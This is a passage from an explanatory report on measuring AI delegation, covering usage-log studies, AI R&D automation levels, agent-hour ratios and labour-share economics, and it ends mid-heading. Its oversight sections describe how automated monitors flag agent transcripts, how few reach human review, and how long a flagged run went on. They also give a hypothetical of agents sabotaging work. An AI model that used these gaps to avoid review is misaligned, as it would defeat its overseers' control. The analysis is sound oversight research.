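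Anthropic's most important omission is non-interactive use, in which Claude Code runs without a person prompting it along the way. Anthropic calls this a substantial share of activity. People presumably make the fewest decisions in these sessions, so the published split probably overstates the human role in Claude Code's work as a whole.

### A different question about the same website

In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups write their own questions for Anthropic Insights. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by one of these groups, a Stanford team, studied 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from two weeks in April and May. The team used a five-level scale of human agency, from AI acting alone to complete human control. The human led and AI assisted in 72% of conversations, while AI acted alone or with minimal human input in 18.2%.

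Less than three months earlier, Anthropic's own labels had put automation on the same website at 44%. People can't have changed their habits that much in that time. Anthropic's labels depend mostly on how much back-and-forth there was, while the Stanford scale depends on who was in charge. A person who knows exactly what they want and asks for it once may therefore count as automating under Anthropic's labels and as leading on the Stanford scale.

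Even within the Stanford study, the amount of delegation depends on the measure. The conversations are mostly human-led when measured by who directs the work. But Shao and colleagues also scored how people phrase their requests in the same conversations, and found that most give vague, high-level goals and ask for everything at once. They describe this prevailing approach as autonomous delegation.

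The breakdown by task is probably more reliable than the totals, because a badly worded question would tend to distort the figures for all tasks in somewhat similar ways. AI acted largely alone in 58.7% of conversations about making presentations and 53.3% of those about converting documents, but only 4.9% of those about personal medical guidance.

The team also graded the stakes by whether an error could be undone, who would see it and how much harm it could do. Of the conversations they could assess, 44% were consequential and another 12% high-stakes. But 34% of all conversations contained no task to assess, so the top two grades make up about 37% of the total. Users copied the output unchanged in 21% of the lowest-stakes conversations and 13% of the high-stakes ones, which is somewhat reassuring. But significant reworking of the output peaked at 60% for consequential tasks and fell to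 52% for high-stakes ones, where more people only tried to understand what Claude had written. Shao and colleagues worry that human oversight could weaken where it matters most.

These findings depend on Claude's labels, which the team checked only lightly. For each question, the team compared Claude's labels with their own on ten conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats. Agreement started at 56%, and they rewrote the questions until it reached 100% on those same ten. A classifier tuned to ten examples can still mislabel many of the other quarter of a million chats. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that some questions worked well on WildChat but produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic. Such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the chats.

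Claude will also give an answer when a conversation doesn't contain enough evidence for one. In a hypothetical example from Anthropic's guidance for researchers, Claude is asked to infer each user's attitude to running. It might record someone who only wanted book recommendations as disliking running because they prefer sitting still. Asking Claude who was in control carries the same risk when a conversation gives little sign either way. Claude is also judging work it partly did itself, and if it systematically underrates or overrates its own part, a larger sample won't correct the error.

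### What OpenAI and Microsoft publish

*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compares OpenAI's published analysis of ChatGPT use with Anthropic's data on Claude, by type of work activity. Making decisions, interpreting information and getting information rank very high among uses of ChatGPT. Consulting and advising, and teaching others, rank high among uses of Claude. People rarely use either for directing others, negotiating or coordinating a team's work.

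A high rank for making decisions does not show that people leave decisions to ChatGPT, because the category describes the activity that a conversation relates to. Someone who asks for the pros and cons of two job offers could fall under it and still choose alone. Bilal and colleagues faced the same problem with financial advice, where the logs ended before the user acted.

The Microsoft work that Anthropic cites in its January edition found that using AI for school is more common in poorer countries, and using it for leisure is more common in richer ones. Anthropic's data show a similar pattern, which gives some confidence that such records capture real differences in what people use AI for. But neither finding separates work that people handed over to AI from work they did with its help, so neither can be used to extend the automation series beyond Anthropic's customers.

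Outsiders have few ways to check any of it. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told Guo in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* that no independent source corroborates the companies' figures. Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, a public platform that collects and analyses real AI conversations. Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers partly addresses this criticism, since the researchers chose the questions and could publish unflattering results. But Anthropic still ran the tool, reviewed the output before release and excluded its Team, Enterprise and API customers, who would account for most business delegation.

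### From shares of conversations to shares of the economy

In these figures, "44% automated" means that 44% of conversations on one company's website were automated, not that AI did 44% of some body of work. In February 2026, more than half of those conversations were personal or coursework. Each conversation counts once, whether it produces a limerick or a merger agreement, and so does an agent session that runs for hours. Hours may be a more informative unit where agents do most of the work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees.

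The API sample covers only traffic that goes directly through Anthropic, according to a footnote in the March edition, so it excludes companies that use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services. If large firms tend to buy AI that way, the Index leaves out much of what they delegate.

The Index's broadest claim, that about 49% of jobs have had at least a quarter of their tasks performed using Claude, is also easy to misread. A "job" here is an occupation, and a task counts once it has appeared often enough in Anthropic's samples. An occupation with twenty listed tasks would qualify once five of them counted, even if 99% of the people in it had never used Claude. The figure describes the range of work that AI has reached, and it can only rise because it accumulates over editions.

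To supplement its usage records, Anthropic launched a survey in April 2026 and linked the answers of about 9,700 respondents to their usage. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. Respondents also rated AI's current abilities in their own jobs higher than the usage records suggested, perhaps because few people do every task in their occupation and because the survey reached heavy users. The respondents weren't representative of workers in general. Around 30% had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US employees, and only 12% were women.

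People who automated more of their work reported learning as much as everyone else, and were more optimistic about pay and job security. These are self-reports, and Anthropic accepts that users' skills could be eroding without them noticing.

Usage records also end when the session does. A log can show that Claude wrote a contract, but not whether a lawyer then rewrote it, filed it unread or threw it away. The records show even less about effects on people who weren't in the conversation. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude reported few layoffs but reduced hiring. Usage data contains no record of the graduates who would otherwise have been hired.

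## Measuring delegation inside AI companies

AI companies use their models to build the next ones, and they can track much more of this work than chat logs record, including whether an agent's code was kept, how much computing power the agent used and how long employees spent checking its work. AI research and development (AI R&D) is probably also where delegation has gone furthest. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes handing a growing share of AI development to AI. Taken far enough, this would lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. Anthropic says it hasn't reached that point.

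In November 2026 Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, divided delegation to AI into three parts in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. A company can hand over work (such as writing research code and preparing training data), review (checking agents' plans and results, and watching for harmful behaviour) and decisions (choosing what to research, and approving steps such as a large training run). Companies publish most about work, where AI's share is highest, and much less about decisions, which matter most for human influence.

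### Six levels of automation

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks AI R&D into more than sixty tasks, such as monitoring a training run, and rates how far AI automates each one on a scale from 0 to 5. Apollo labels these automation levels AL0 to AL5.

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0: not used | Nothing useful | Everything |
| AL1: marginal | Helps occasionally, for example by looking things up | Work as before |
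| AL2: assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Do most of the driving and review everything |
| AL3: collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | Make the calls and put the pieces together |
| AL4: leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct course and approve the output |
| AL5: autonomous | Does the task from end to end | Little or nothing |

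The step from AL3 to AL4 matters most for AI's decision share. At AL3 a person still makes choices throughout the task, but at AL4 they mainly set the goal and approve the result, leaving many of the smaller choices in between to AI.

Anthropic applied the scale to its own AI R&D in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any part that Anthropic measured. At least 64% of the work was therefore at AL3, where people still make the decisions.

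The 26% is probably the most useful figure any AI company has published about delegation, because it had room to rise and it separates leading a task from helping with it. It is still rough. Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective, and its list describes how people do AI R&D today, so it could miss new tasks or keep counting ones that AI makes unnecessary. The share can also jump when many tasks cross from AL3 to AL4 at about the same time, even if AI has been improving steadily at all of them.

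A company-wide average can also hide a project that runs almost without people. Suppose a company has ten lines of research, each with ten equally important tasks, and AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks. AI could be leading two or three tasks in every line, with people doing much of the rest, or it could be leading every task in two lines and six in a third. Apollo therefore wants companies to report levels for each type of task and to flag any line of research in which AI leads everything.

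### AI's share of the code

Before Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's code. By the second quarter of 2026 it wrote more than 80%, The Decoder reported, and in November Anthropic put the figure at more than 90%. This indicator is now close to saturation, because it can rise by less than ten more percentage points whether people keep directing the work closely or stop looking at it altogether. Much of the increase in work led by Claude came after most of the rise in AI's share of code.

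AI's share of code can also rise without people writing any less. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code per day as they had in 2024, according to The Decoder. If they had still written as much themselves as in 2024 and AI had written the rest, AI's share would have reached 87.5%. That probably isn't what happened, but the share alone isn't enough to rule it out.

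Some of the extra code is for jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. *How AI is Transforming Work at Anthropic* puts these at 27% of Claude-assisted work, including fixes for small annoyances that engineers used to tolerate. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, calls the fraction of work done by AI relatively useless because having AI changes what work a company does. This is a good objection to using the fraction to measure how much human work AI has replaced, but the fraction is still useful for measuring how much of the company's current output depends on AI.

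AI can also write most of a company's code while people take part in nearly every change. Suppose AI writes 95% of the code, but a person steers or contributes to 90% of the code changes. The first figure measures who wrote the code, and the second measures whether a person was involved. The 10% of changes that needed no human would be more informative about delegation. But "steers or contributes" is a low bar, because it covers both an engineer who redesigned a change and one who typed a single sentence.

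### Agent hours

The ratio of agent hours to human hours has no maximum, so it can't saturate, but it inflates very easily. Anthropic's ratio of six to one for August 2026 covers the whole company. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study by Wilmers and colleagues, gives a ratio of 19 to one for the company's research organisation. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. This figure is more comparable to Anthropic's 19 than to its six, because both cover research organisations. Even then, a "workday" of agent effort may not mean eight hours of an agent running.

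*Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, points out that Anthropic's ratio also leaves out agents that run entirely on their own. Including them could change the ratio a lot. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August, or about 5 million agent hours a week if they ran around the clock. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company has more than 3,500 employees. At 40 hours a week, 3,500 people work 140,000 hours, so there would be about 36 agent hours for every employee hour. The true figure could be well below that, since some of the 30,000 agents may have been idle.

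Idle time is a serious problem for any such count. Claude spends about 80% of the elapsed time in Anthropic's interactive sessions waiting for a person to respond, so counting the hours that sessions are open would give a total about five times as high as counting the hours Claude works.

One large project can also dominate the ratio. To solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents for 88 hours, or 880,000 agent hours. At a company with 1,000 researchers who each work 40 hours a week, this project would raise the ratio for that week by 22. Yet the people in charge might have made only one more big decision than usual, the decision to attempt the problem.

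None of these counts measures how much AI contributed to progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic from August to October 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Globaia's summary, METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times, and attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI. It found that most of the gain came from AI helping researchers, and that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. A doubling is large, but far smaller than the eightfold increase in code or the 19-to-one ratio of hours might suggest.

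### Spending and staff

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics, some of which avoid counting what agents produce. One is capital share, which is spending on computing power as a percentage of all AI R&D spending:

capital share = compute spending ÷ total AI R&D spending

If a company spends $8 billion on compute and $2 billion on everything else, mostly researchers' pay, its capital share is 80%. A rise in that share could mean that AI is replacing researchers, but it could also mean that the company is training a bigger model. Doubling the compute budget to do so would raise the share to 89% even if the same people made all the same decisions. Chan and colleagues therefore also want to know how companies divide their compute, since automation should shift some of it from training to running models internally.

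Another of their metrics is the number of researchers, which might fall as AI takes over their work. At Anthropic this metric would have been misleading, because the company roughly tripled in size over a year while it delegated more. Seniority was more informative, as junior employees fell from 27% to 9% of technical hires between early 2025 and 2026. This suggests demand for some kinds of human work has fallen, but the people who remain could have more influence than before.

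### How much agent activity people review

Apollo estimates that people review less than 0.01% of agent activity at the leading companies. The estimate for Anthropic combines three figures that the company has published:

1. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week. A transcript is the record of what an agent did in one session.
2. They flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 million to 100 million a week.
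3. People read about 50 of the flagged transcripts each week, or 0.00005% to 0.0001% of the total.

Apollo infers that 0.001% to 0.01% of OpenAI's internal coding sessions reached human review. Anthropic's figures cover only its most-used internal platform, and the companies may divide agents' activity into sessions differently. The transcripts seem to be short. If the 30,000 agents produced all of them while running non-stop, each transcript would cover about three to six minutes.

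These percentages count what people read after monitors have gone through the rest, so such low figures don't mean there is no oversight. Suppose that ten of 50 million transcripts contain serious sabotage. Someone who read 50 at random would have about a one in 100,000 chance of finding any of the ten. If monitors flagged nine of them and included all nine in the 50, that person would see nine of the ten while reviewing the same 0.0001% of the activity.

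The share also counts only dedicated safety review. It leaves out engineers' checks of their own agents' work, as well as other safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists reviews of code changes, isolated environments that restrict what agents can reach, and classifiers that block certain actions. But these safeguards don't guarantee that a person understands the work. Even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write.

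So the share of transcripts that people read matters less than the quality of the filtering. That share would halve if agents produced twice as many transcripts and people still read 50 a week, even if the monitors picked out the same cases. At Anthropic, only about one flagged transcript in 2,000 reaches a person, after further automated filtering and AI-written summaries. The company says it did not run extensive evaluations of the summarisation and human review steps, and Apollo found no published seeded-error test of the reviewers at either company.

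Apollo prefers to track how long people take to deal with a problem. Its measure adds up the time from an agent's action to the flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to a fix. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, a monitor raised a flag within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Counting only the time to review would have made the response look much faster than it was.

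Apollo also warns that at 50 transcripts a week, people would need almost two years to review 5,000 flags from a serious incident. This is less convincing, since Anthropic's monitors already raise 20 times that many flags every week and people read hardly any of them. In an emergency, the company would presumably assign more reviewers and look for the common cause. But a sudden increase in the delay would still be good evidence that reviewers could not keep up.

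### The oversight gap

What matters is whether the amount of oversight is enough. Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI R&D as understanding the process and using that understanding to control it, for example by checking AI's output for errors. They then define a gap:

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

Suppose a team makes 1,000 code changes a week that need careful reading, and people read 900 of them, leaving a gap of 100. A year later, agents produce 5,000 such changes a week and people read 2,000. Oversight has more than doubled, but the gap has grown to 3,000. If the staff had the time and knowledge to read 3,500, they had the capacity to read 1,500 more than they did, so half of the gap came from a choice not to use that capacity.

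Automation can narrow or widen the gap. Agents leave logs that are easier to audit than most human work, companies can monitor them more continuously than employees would accept, and better models may make fewer mistakes. But agents also produce more to check, their results may be harder to understand, and researchers who stop doing the work may lose the knowledge they need to spot errors. Faster progress could also raise the stakes of each decision. Chan and colleagues don't predict which effects will be larger, so they want data.

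Real oversight is harder to divide into units than code changes are. People also disagree about how much of it is necessary, so the paper focuses on changes in the amount needed. Its most direct test compares the share of AI-generated work with defects at different levels of oversight. If unread changes fail much more often than similar changes that someone read, the unread ones probably needed more attention. If the share with defects rises while oversight stays the same, the need for oversight has probably grown.

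In a study published by Anthropic, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who had not, and found no difference between agent-written and human-written code in how often someone later deleted or reversed it. This is encouraging evidence about the average quality of agent-written code. But engineers chose when to adopt agents, and someone has to notice a mistake before reversing it. Commits (sets of saved code changes) per engineer also rose about fivefold after December 2025, so if the error rate stayed constant, errors per engineer would have risen about fivefold too.

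Chan and colleagues suggest measuring human oversight with software that automatically records how researchers divide their time. Anthropic's data give a partial view. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the share of employees' interactive Claude sessions devoted to managing agents, such as building tools to monitor them, rose from 10% to 22%. That could mean that oversight has increased, or that the same level of oversight takes more time because there are many more agents. A fall would also be ambiguous, since researchers might have better tools or might have stopped checking. Time records therefore need to be paired with defect rates, and collecting them raises a privacy problem for the researchers.

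### Who makes the big decisions

Apollo finds that companies have delegated decisions less than work or review. People still set the higher-level research directions, and senior staff such as chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees still control consequential approvals. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about code. The evidence on approvals comes largely from the companies' own policies, including an OpenAI statement from 2024. Such policies show who has the right to decide, but not how much of the decision AI prepared.

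There are signs that AI is starting to take over decisions about what research to do. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and setting the direction was the only meaningful role left to a person. How much influence that leaves depends on how specific the direction is. A researcher who asks agents to test whether one particular change makes training cheaper has decided most of what will happen, while one who asks them to make training cheaper lets them choose which ideas to try. Both cases might be recorded as a person setting the direction. Similarly, the finding that Claude Code users made most of the planning decisions doesn't show how specific those decisions were.

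Competition gives companies a reason to delegate more to AI. If an agent spends 80% of a session waiting for a person and 20% working, eliminating the waits would cut the session to a fifth of its length, while making the agent infinitely fast would shorten it by only a fifth. Apollo expects this to push companies into delegating review and then decisions. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that Wilmers and colleagues don't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. It may not if one person has several agents running and an idle one costs little. But employees can supervise only a limited number of agents, and a rival that needed fewer human decisions could run more of them.

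Chan and colleagues propose measuring this part of the process with a survey about AI's role in high-stakes decisions. Each time a company set its research priorities, started a major training run or deployed a model, the people involved would report what AI contributed and how closely they had checked it. There are few such decisions, so ten thousand extra agents would not distort the result. However, the company would first have to define which decisions are high-stakes, and the answers would be self-reports. For example, an executive who approves a training run based on a memo might not know that AI chose the options in the memo.

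They also propose permission lists, which set out what AI systems may do without approval, what needs a person's approval and what needs only a later review. If a company raised the cost limit from $1,000 to $50,000 for experiments that agents can start without approval, the list would record that transfer of authority on the day it happened, even if no agent had used it yet. Apollo suggests a similar measure, how much computing power agents can use on experiments they choose themselves. Both measures are harder to inflate than agent hours. Neither shows whether people scrutinise the requests that still need approval, and a company could keep the same formal limits while its staff approved everything.

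Chan and colleagues consider the survey, time records and permission lists the most feasible ways for companies to start tracking oversight. They suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for the more sensitive figures, including capital share and AI's role in high-stakes decisions. They think the measures are most useful in combination. For example, if AI became more involved in major decisions while more of its work was found to be defective, that would be more worrying than either change alone.

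Outsiders would also need to check the figures, and so far their access has been limited. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. A planned check of how much computing power the company devotes to safety was also dropped midway through the assessment. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and have them monitor measures such as the share of AI R&D that Claude leads.

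## Measuring AI's share of production, income and spending

AI companies can count agent hours because the agents run on the companies' systems. Nobody keeps such a count for a whole economy, so economists rely on surveys of firms and on the national accounts, the official statistics of what a country produces, earns and spends. The surveys mostly ask whether a firm uses AI at all. Statisticians designed the accounts for an economy in which people do the work and use machines as tools.

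### Firms that use AI

The simplest economic indicator is an adoption rate:

adoption rate = firms that use AI ÷ all firms

The Census Bureau asks a representative sample of US businesses about their AI use every two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share using AI ranged from 17% to 20% between December 2025 and early May 2026. TechInformed reported a rate of just over 21% for the second quarter. Firms have also become better at predicting their AI use. In late 2025, slightly over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, close to the actual rate.

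The measured rate of AI adoption depends heavily on how firms are weighted and who is surveyed. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that weighting firms by their number of employees raises the rate from 18% to 32%, because large firms use AI more. The weighted rate is the share of employees who work at a firm that uses AI, not the share who use it themselves. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the 18% of firms with a survey of individuals, in which about 41% said they used generative AI for work. A survey of senior leaders gave a much higher figure still.

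The Census series also has a break in November 2025, when the question changed from covering AI use in "producing goods or services" to covering its use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery that used AI only for advertising could have answered no in October and yes in December without changing how it used AI.

Even a perfectly accurate adoption rate would be a poor measure of delegation. Coyle and Poquiz note in *Making AI Count* (2025) that adoption surveys typically record whether a firm has adopted AI but not how much it uses or what kind. The rate could therefore stay at 21% while the amount of work done by AI grew tenfold.

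### Tasks and labour's share

Economists often relate AI use to work by breaking work into tasks. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) treats all production as a range of tasks that either labour or capital can perform, where capital includes machines and software. Making a shirt, for example, takes design, spinning, weaving, accounting and sales.

The model lines the tasks up from N − 1 to N, with those that people are relatively best at towards the top. Technology can automate every task up to a point I. Firms use capital for tasks below I and people for those above it. In the simplest case, where each task always takes a fixed share of spending:

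labour's share of income = N − I

Suppose N is 1 and I is 0.4. People then do 60% of the tasks and receive 60% of the income. If automation raises I to 0.5, labour's share falls to 50%. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the displacement effect. If new tasks then appear that people do better than machines, N might rise to 1.1 while the oldest tasks drop out, and labour's share would return to 60%. This is the reinstatement effect, which in their account explains why two centuries of machinery did not push labour's share towards zero.

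A falling share need not mean falling pay, because:

total pay = value added × labour's share

If workers get 60% of the $100 million of value an industry adds, their total pay is $60 million. If automation cuts their share to 50% but raises value added to $130 million, their total pay rises to $65 million. If value added rises only to $110 million, their total pay falls to $55 million. Workers therefore do worst when automation is barely more productive than the workers it replaces. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), which models AI specifically, finds that wages can rise while labour's share falls, because output grows faster than wages.

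Long-run results depend heavily on whether new tasks appear. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), labour's share of income settles at about 40% if no new tasks appear and about 60% if they balance automation. Kulveit and colleagues disagree with economists who expect AI to follow the pattern of past automation mainly about whether it will leave people any new tasks to move into.

The share of tasks automated would be a good indicator of delegation, but nobody observes it directly for a whole economy. Acemoglu and Restrepo infer changes in it from changes in each industry's labour share. They remove what shifts in wages and capital costs can explain, and attribute the rest to a change in how tasks are divided between people and machines. They found that in the US, displacement of workers from existing tasks was stronger in the 30 years before their study than in earlier decades,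 and reinstatement of workers through new tasks was much weaker. The method can't separate AI from robots or ordinary software, and its estimates can't serve as an independent check on labour's share because they are derived from it.

### Half the tasks for 5% of the cost

Suppose a department pays $10 million a year for 100 equally costly tasks. It hands 50 of them to AI, which does them for $0.25 million in total, and still pays people $5 million for the rest.

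- AI's share by tasks: 50 ÷ 100 = 50%
- AI's share by cost: $0.25 million ÷ $5.25 million = 4.8%

If the price of AI then halved, its share by cost would drop to 2.4%, although it would be doing the same work. A small share of spending is therefore no evidence that people still do most of the work.

How far the two shares diverge depends on what the department does with the cheaper tasks. The full version of Acemoglu and Restrepo's formula covers this. If workers and AI are each equally productive across tasks, it reduces to:

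labour's share = 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − Γ) ÷ Γ) × p^(1 − σ))

Here Γ is the fraction of tasks that people do, and p is the cost of a task done by AI relative to one done by a person. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily buyers shift towards tasks that have become cheaper. In the department, Γ is 0.5 and p is 0.05.

| σ | What the department does | AI's share by cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Buys the same 100 tasks as before | 4.8% |
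| 1 | Spends as much on AI's tasks as on people's, and gets 20 times as many of them | 50% |
| 2 | Shifts most of its spending to AI's tasks | 95% |

AI can do the same kinds of task in all three rows, but its share by cost ranges from almost nothing to almost everything because demand responds differently to price in each. For example, a firm needs only so much payroll processing, whereas firms seem to want more software whenever it gets cheaper. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* predicts that AI will erode labour's share if the elasticity between labour and AI is above 1.

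The ratio of AI spending to payroll has the same weakness. In the department, it is $0.25 million ÷ $5 million, or 5%. Any finance office has both numbers, so a firm could easily calculate the ratio and report it every quarter. But it would fall if AI suppliers cut prices and rise if the firm laid off workers for unrelated reasons. It is best published next to a count of tasks.

### Why labour's share moves for other reasons

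Labour's share of income depends on who gets the $4.75 million the department saved. Suppose the department is a firm that sells its work for $10 million and used to spend all of that on pay.

| | Rivals force the price down to cost | The firm keeps its price |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | $5 million (95%) | $5 million (50%) |
| AI supplier | $0.25 million (5%) | $0.25 million (2.5%) |
| Owners | $0 | $4.75 million (47.5%) |

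AI does half the tasks whether or not the firm has enough market power to keep its price unchanged, but labour's share falls sharply only if the firm has that power. The owners could also have cut labour's share without AI by raising prices.

A housing shortage can also lower labour's share across the whole economy by raising rents, which count as income from capital. The national accounts include the rent homeowners would have paid if they didn't own their homes. Self-employment makes labour's share harder to measure. A plumber's earnings, for example, are partly pay for work and partly a return on the van and tools, and statisticians have to estimate the split. If the plumber sets up a company and takes profits instead of a salary, labour's recorded share can fall even though the work hasn't changed.

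These choices explain why published figures differ so much. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* gives the best-known figure, which covers businesses outside farming and includes an estimate for the self-employed. The same series peaked at 66.2% in 1960, according to Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses a broader measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of all domestic income, which also covers government and housing. The year 2026 may be the only one since 1929 in which that share is below half. Kulveit and colleagues used another dataset and described a stable 60%. Most of the apparent drop from their 60% to the latest 49.6% comes from switching series.

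Capital's share of income is roughly what remains after labor's share, about 47% on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure. It includes income from AI, but also from office buildings, patents and market power.

AI has probably had little to do with the fall in workers' share of income so far. Economists disagree about how much of the long decline comes from weaker bargaining power, automation and changes in how business income is recorded, according to International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026). Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg for *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (2026) that the recent productivity gains mostly predate AI.

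The New York Fed's *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) reaches a similar view. It dates the start of the sustained decline to the early 2000s, long before ChatGPT, and lists technology, the rise of "superstar" firms and higher markups (prices further above cost) among the causes researchers have studied. After the pandemic, labour's share fell again, to 1.6 percentage points below its earlier level, in a pattern much like earlier recoveries. The fall occurred within industries, not because activity moved to industries that employ fewer people. This is decent evidence against a break in the trend, but the industry-level analysis ends in 2024, and automation would also lower labour's share within industries.

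In November 2026 Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said AI had caused "relatively little displacement" of workers, though he saw signs of it among younger and less experienced ones, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). If AI starts to reduce labour's share of income, its effect will at first be hard to distinguish from the effects of other causes.

### AI's own share of GDP

Kulveit and colleagues asked for AI's share of GDP as a category of its own. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, have made an estimate for the US. They imagine that every data centre and AI lab is on an island, which imports electricity and human labour and sells AI services to everyone else. The island's GDP is then:

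AI GDP = AI services + model training − imported electricity and labour

Training counts as investment, much as research does in ordinary GDP.

| $ billion | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI services | 27.7 | 67.8 | 164.4 |
| Model training | 18.5 | 45.2 | 109.6 |
| Electricity | −2.3 | −5.9 | −11.9 |
| Labour | −1.9 | −4.7 | −11.3 |
| AI GDP | 41.9 | 102.5 | 250.7 |

The 2025 total is about as large as the revenue of US passenger airlines. US GDP was roughly $30 trillion that year, so AI's share was a little over 0.8%. The AI services in the table came to about 1% of the roughly $15 trillion that US employers spend each year on pay and benefits. Excluding services that went to consumers and foreign buyers would lower that percentage.

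Korinek and McKelvey modelled these figures rather than taking them from company accounts. They started with estimates of data centres' electricity use, worked out how many hours of chip time it would power, and priced those hours at rental rates. They assumed that half of all computing went to training and that AI services were worth 1.5 times the computing they used. A separate estimate based on chip sales was broadly consistent, which makes the order of magnitude believable.

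AI GDP grew by about 145% a year in current dollars and about 2,600% a year after adjusting for quality. For AI services, the adjustment uses the price of the cheapest model at each fixed level of test performance. That price per token (a fragment of a word) fell by about 97% a year, but models also gave longer answers, so the cost of a given result fell by only about 94%.

At 2023 prices, AI GDP in 2025 would have been $31 trillion, about as large as the entire US economy. Customers would never have bought that much at those prices, so the figure doesn't show that AI does half of all the work. As in the department example, the result depends on whether AI's output is valued at what it costs now, which gives 0.8%, or at what it used to cost, which gives $31 trillion. Better test scores may also be worth much less to a business than the adjustment implies.

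For decades, the output of computer chips grew enormously, but their prices fell nearly as fast, so their share of GDP stayed modest. Korinek and McKelvey think AI could depart from this pattern once it can replace people broadly, because buyers would then compare its price with human wages instead of with last year's AI. Its price might then fall more slowly, and its share of GDP could jump. AI's share of GDP might therefore be a late warning sign, staying low for years and rising only after the delegation had happened.

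### What the national accounts miss

Coyle and Poquiz describe several ways the accounts miss AI's work. Surveys of business spending tend to group AI services with other software. The 2025 edition of the international accounting standard recognises AI as a distinct type of software, which should help, but a firm whose office software gains an AI assistant may not see a separate charge to report. Free use is also largely missing from measured consumption. In May 2025, about 15.5 million of ChatGPT's estimated 400 million weekly users, or roughly 4%, paid for its standard plan. Korinek and McKelvey's method includes free use because it starts from computing power rather than sales.

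Work that AI does inside a firm is even harder to measure. A newspaper might have AI draft its routine articles and keep a few editors to check them. Employment statistics would show fewer people with the job title of journalist, but not that AI now writes the first drafts. Coyle and Poquiz compare this with steam power. Accounts from the time would have shown more engines and more cotton, but seeing the factory system would have required counting factories and urban textile workers. They want surveys of what tasks people do and how they spend their time at work, which would also be far more useful than employment statistics for measuring delegation.

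GDP counts final products, so it doesn't change when a company replaces a service it buys with cheaper AI and still sells the same goods for the same money. *AI Dark Output* by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, gives the example of a company that stops buying a $10,000 human-resources service and has AI do the job in-house for $10. SemiAnalysis concludes that GDP falls by $9,990. That is wrong unless the company also cuts its prices, because the $9,990 moves from the provider's income to the company's profit. The argument works better for households. Someone who pays $0.50 for an AI-drafted will instead of $150 to a lawyer reduces measured spending on legal services by $149.50. Statisticians have no standard unit of legal work, so they may record this as a fall in output instead of a fall in price.

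In both examples, the AI supplier records a tiny sale, while someone else's income changes by hundreds of times or a thousand times that amount. Some of the value of AI hardware is also missing from the statistics. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* examines the entries where the value added by Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, could plausibly appear, and argues that US GDP misses most of it.

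SemiAnalysis also estimates that AI could credibly take over or speed up tasks that cost about $1.5 trillion in US wages. This figure measures exposure to AI rather than actual delegation, and SemiAnalysis says most of its evidence is of AI helping workers, not replacing them.

### Who gets the income and whose demand counts

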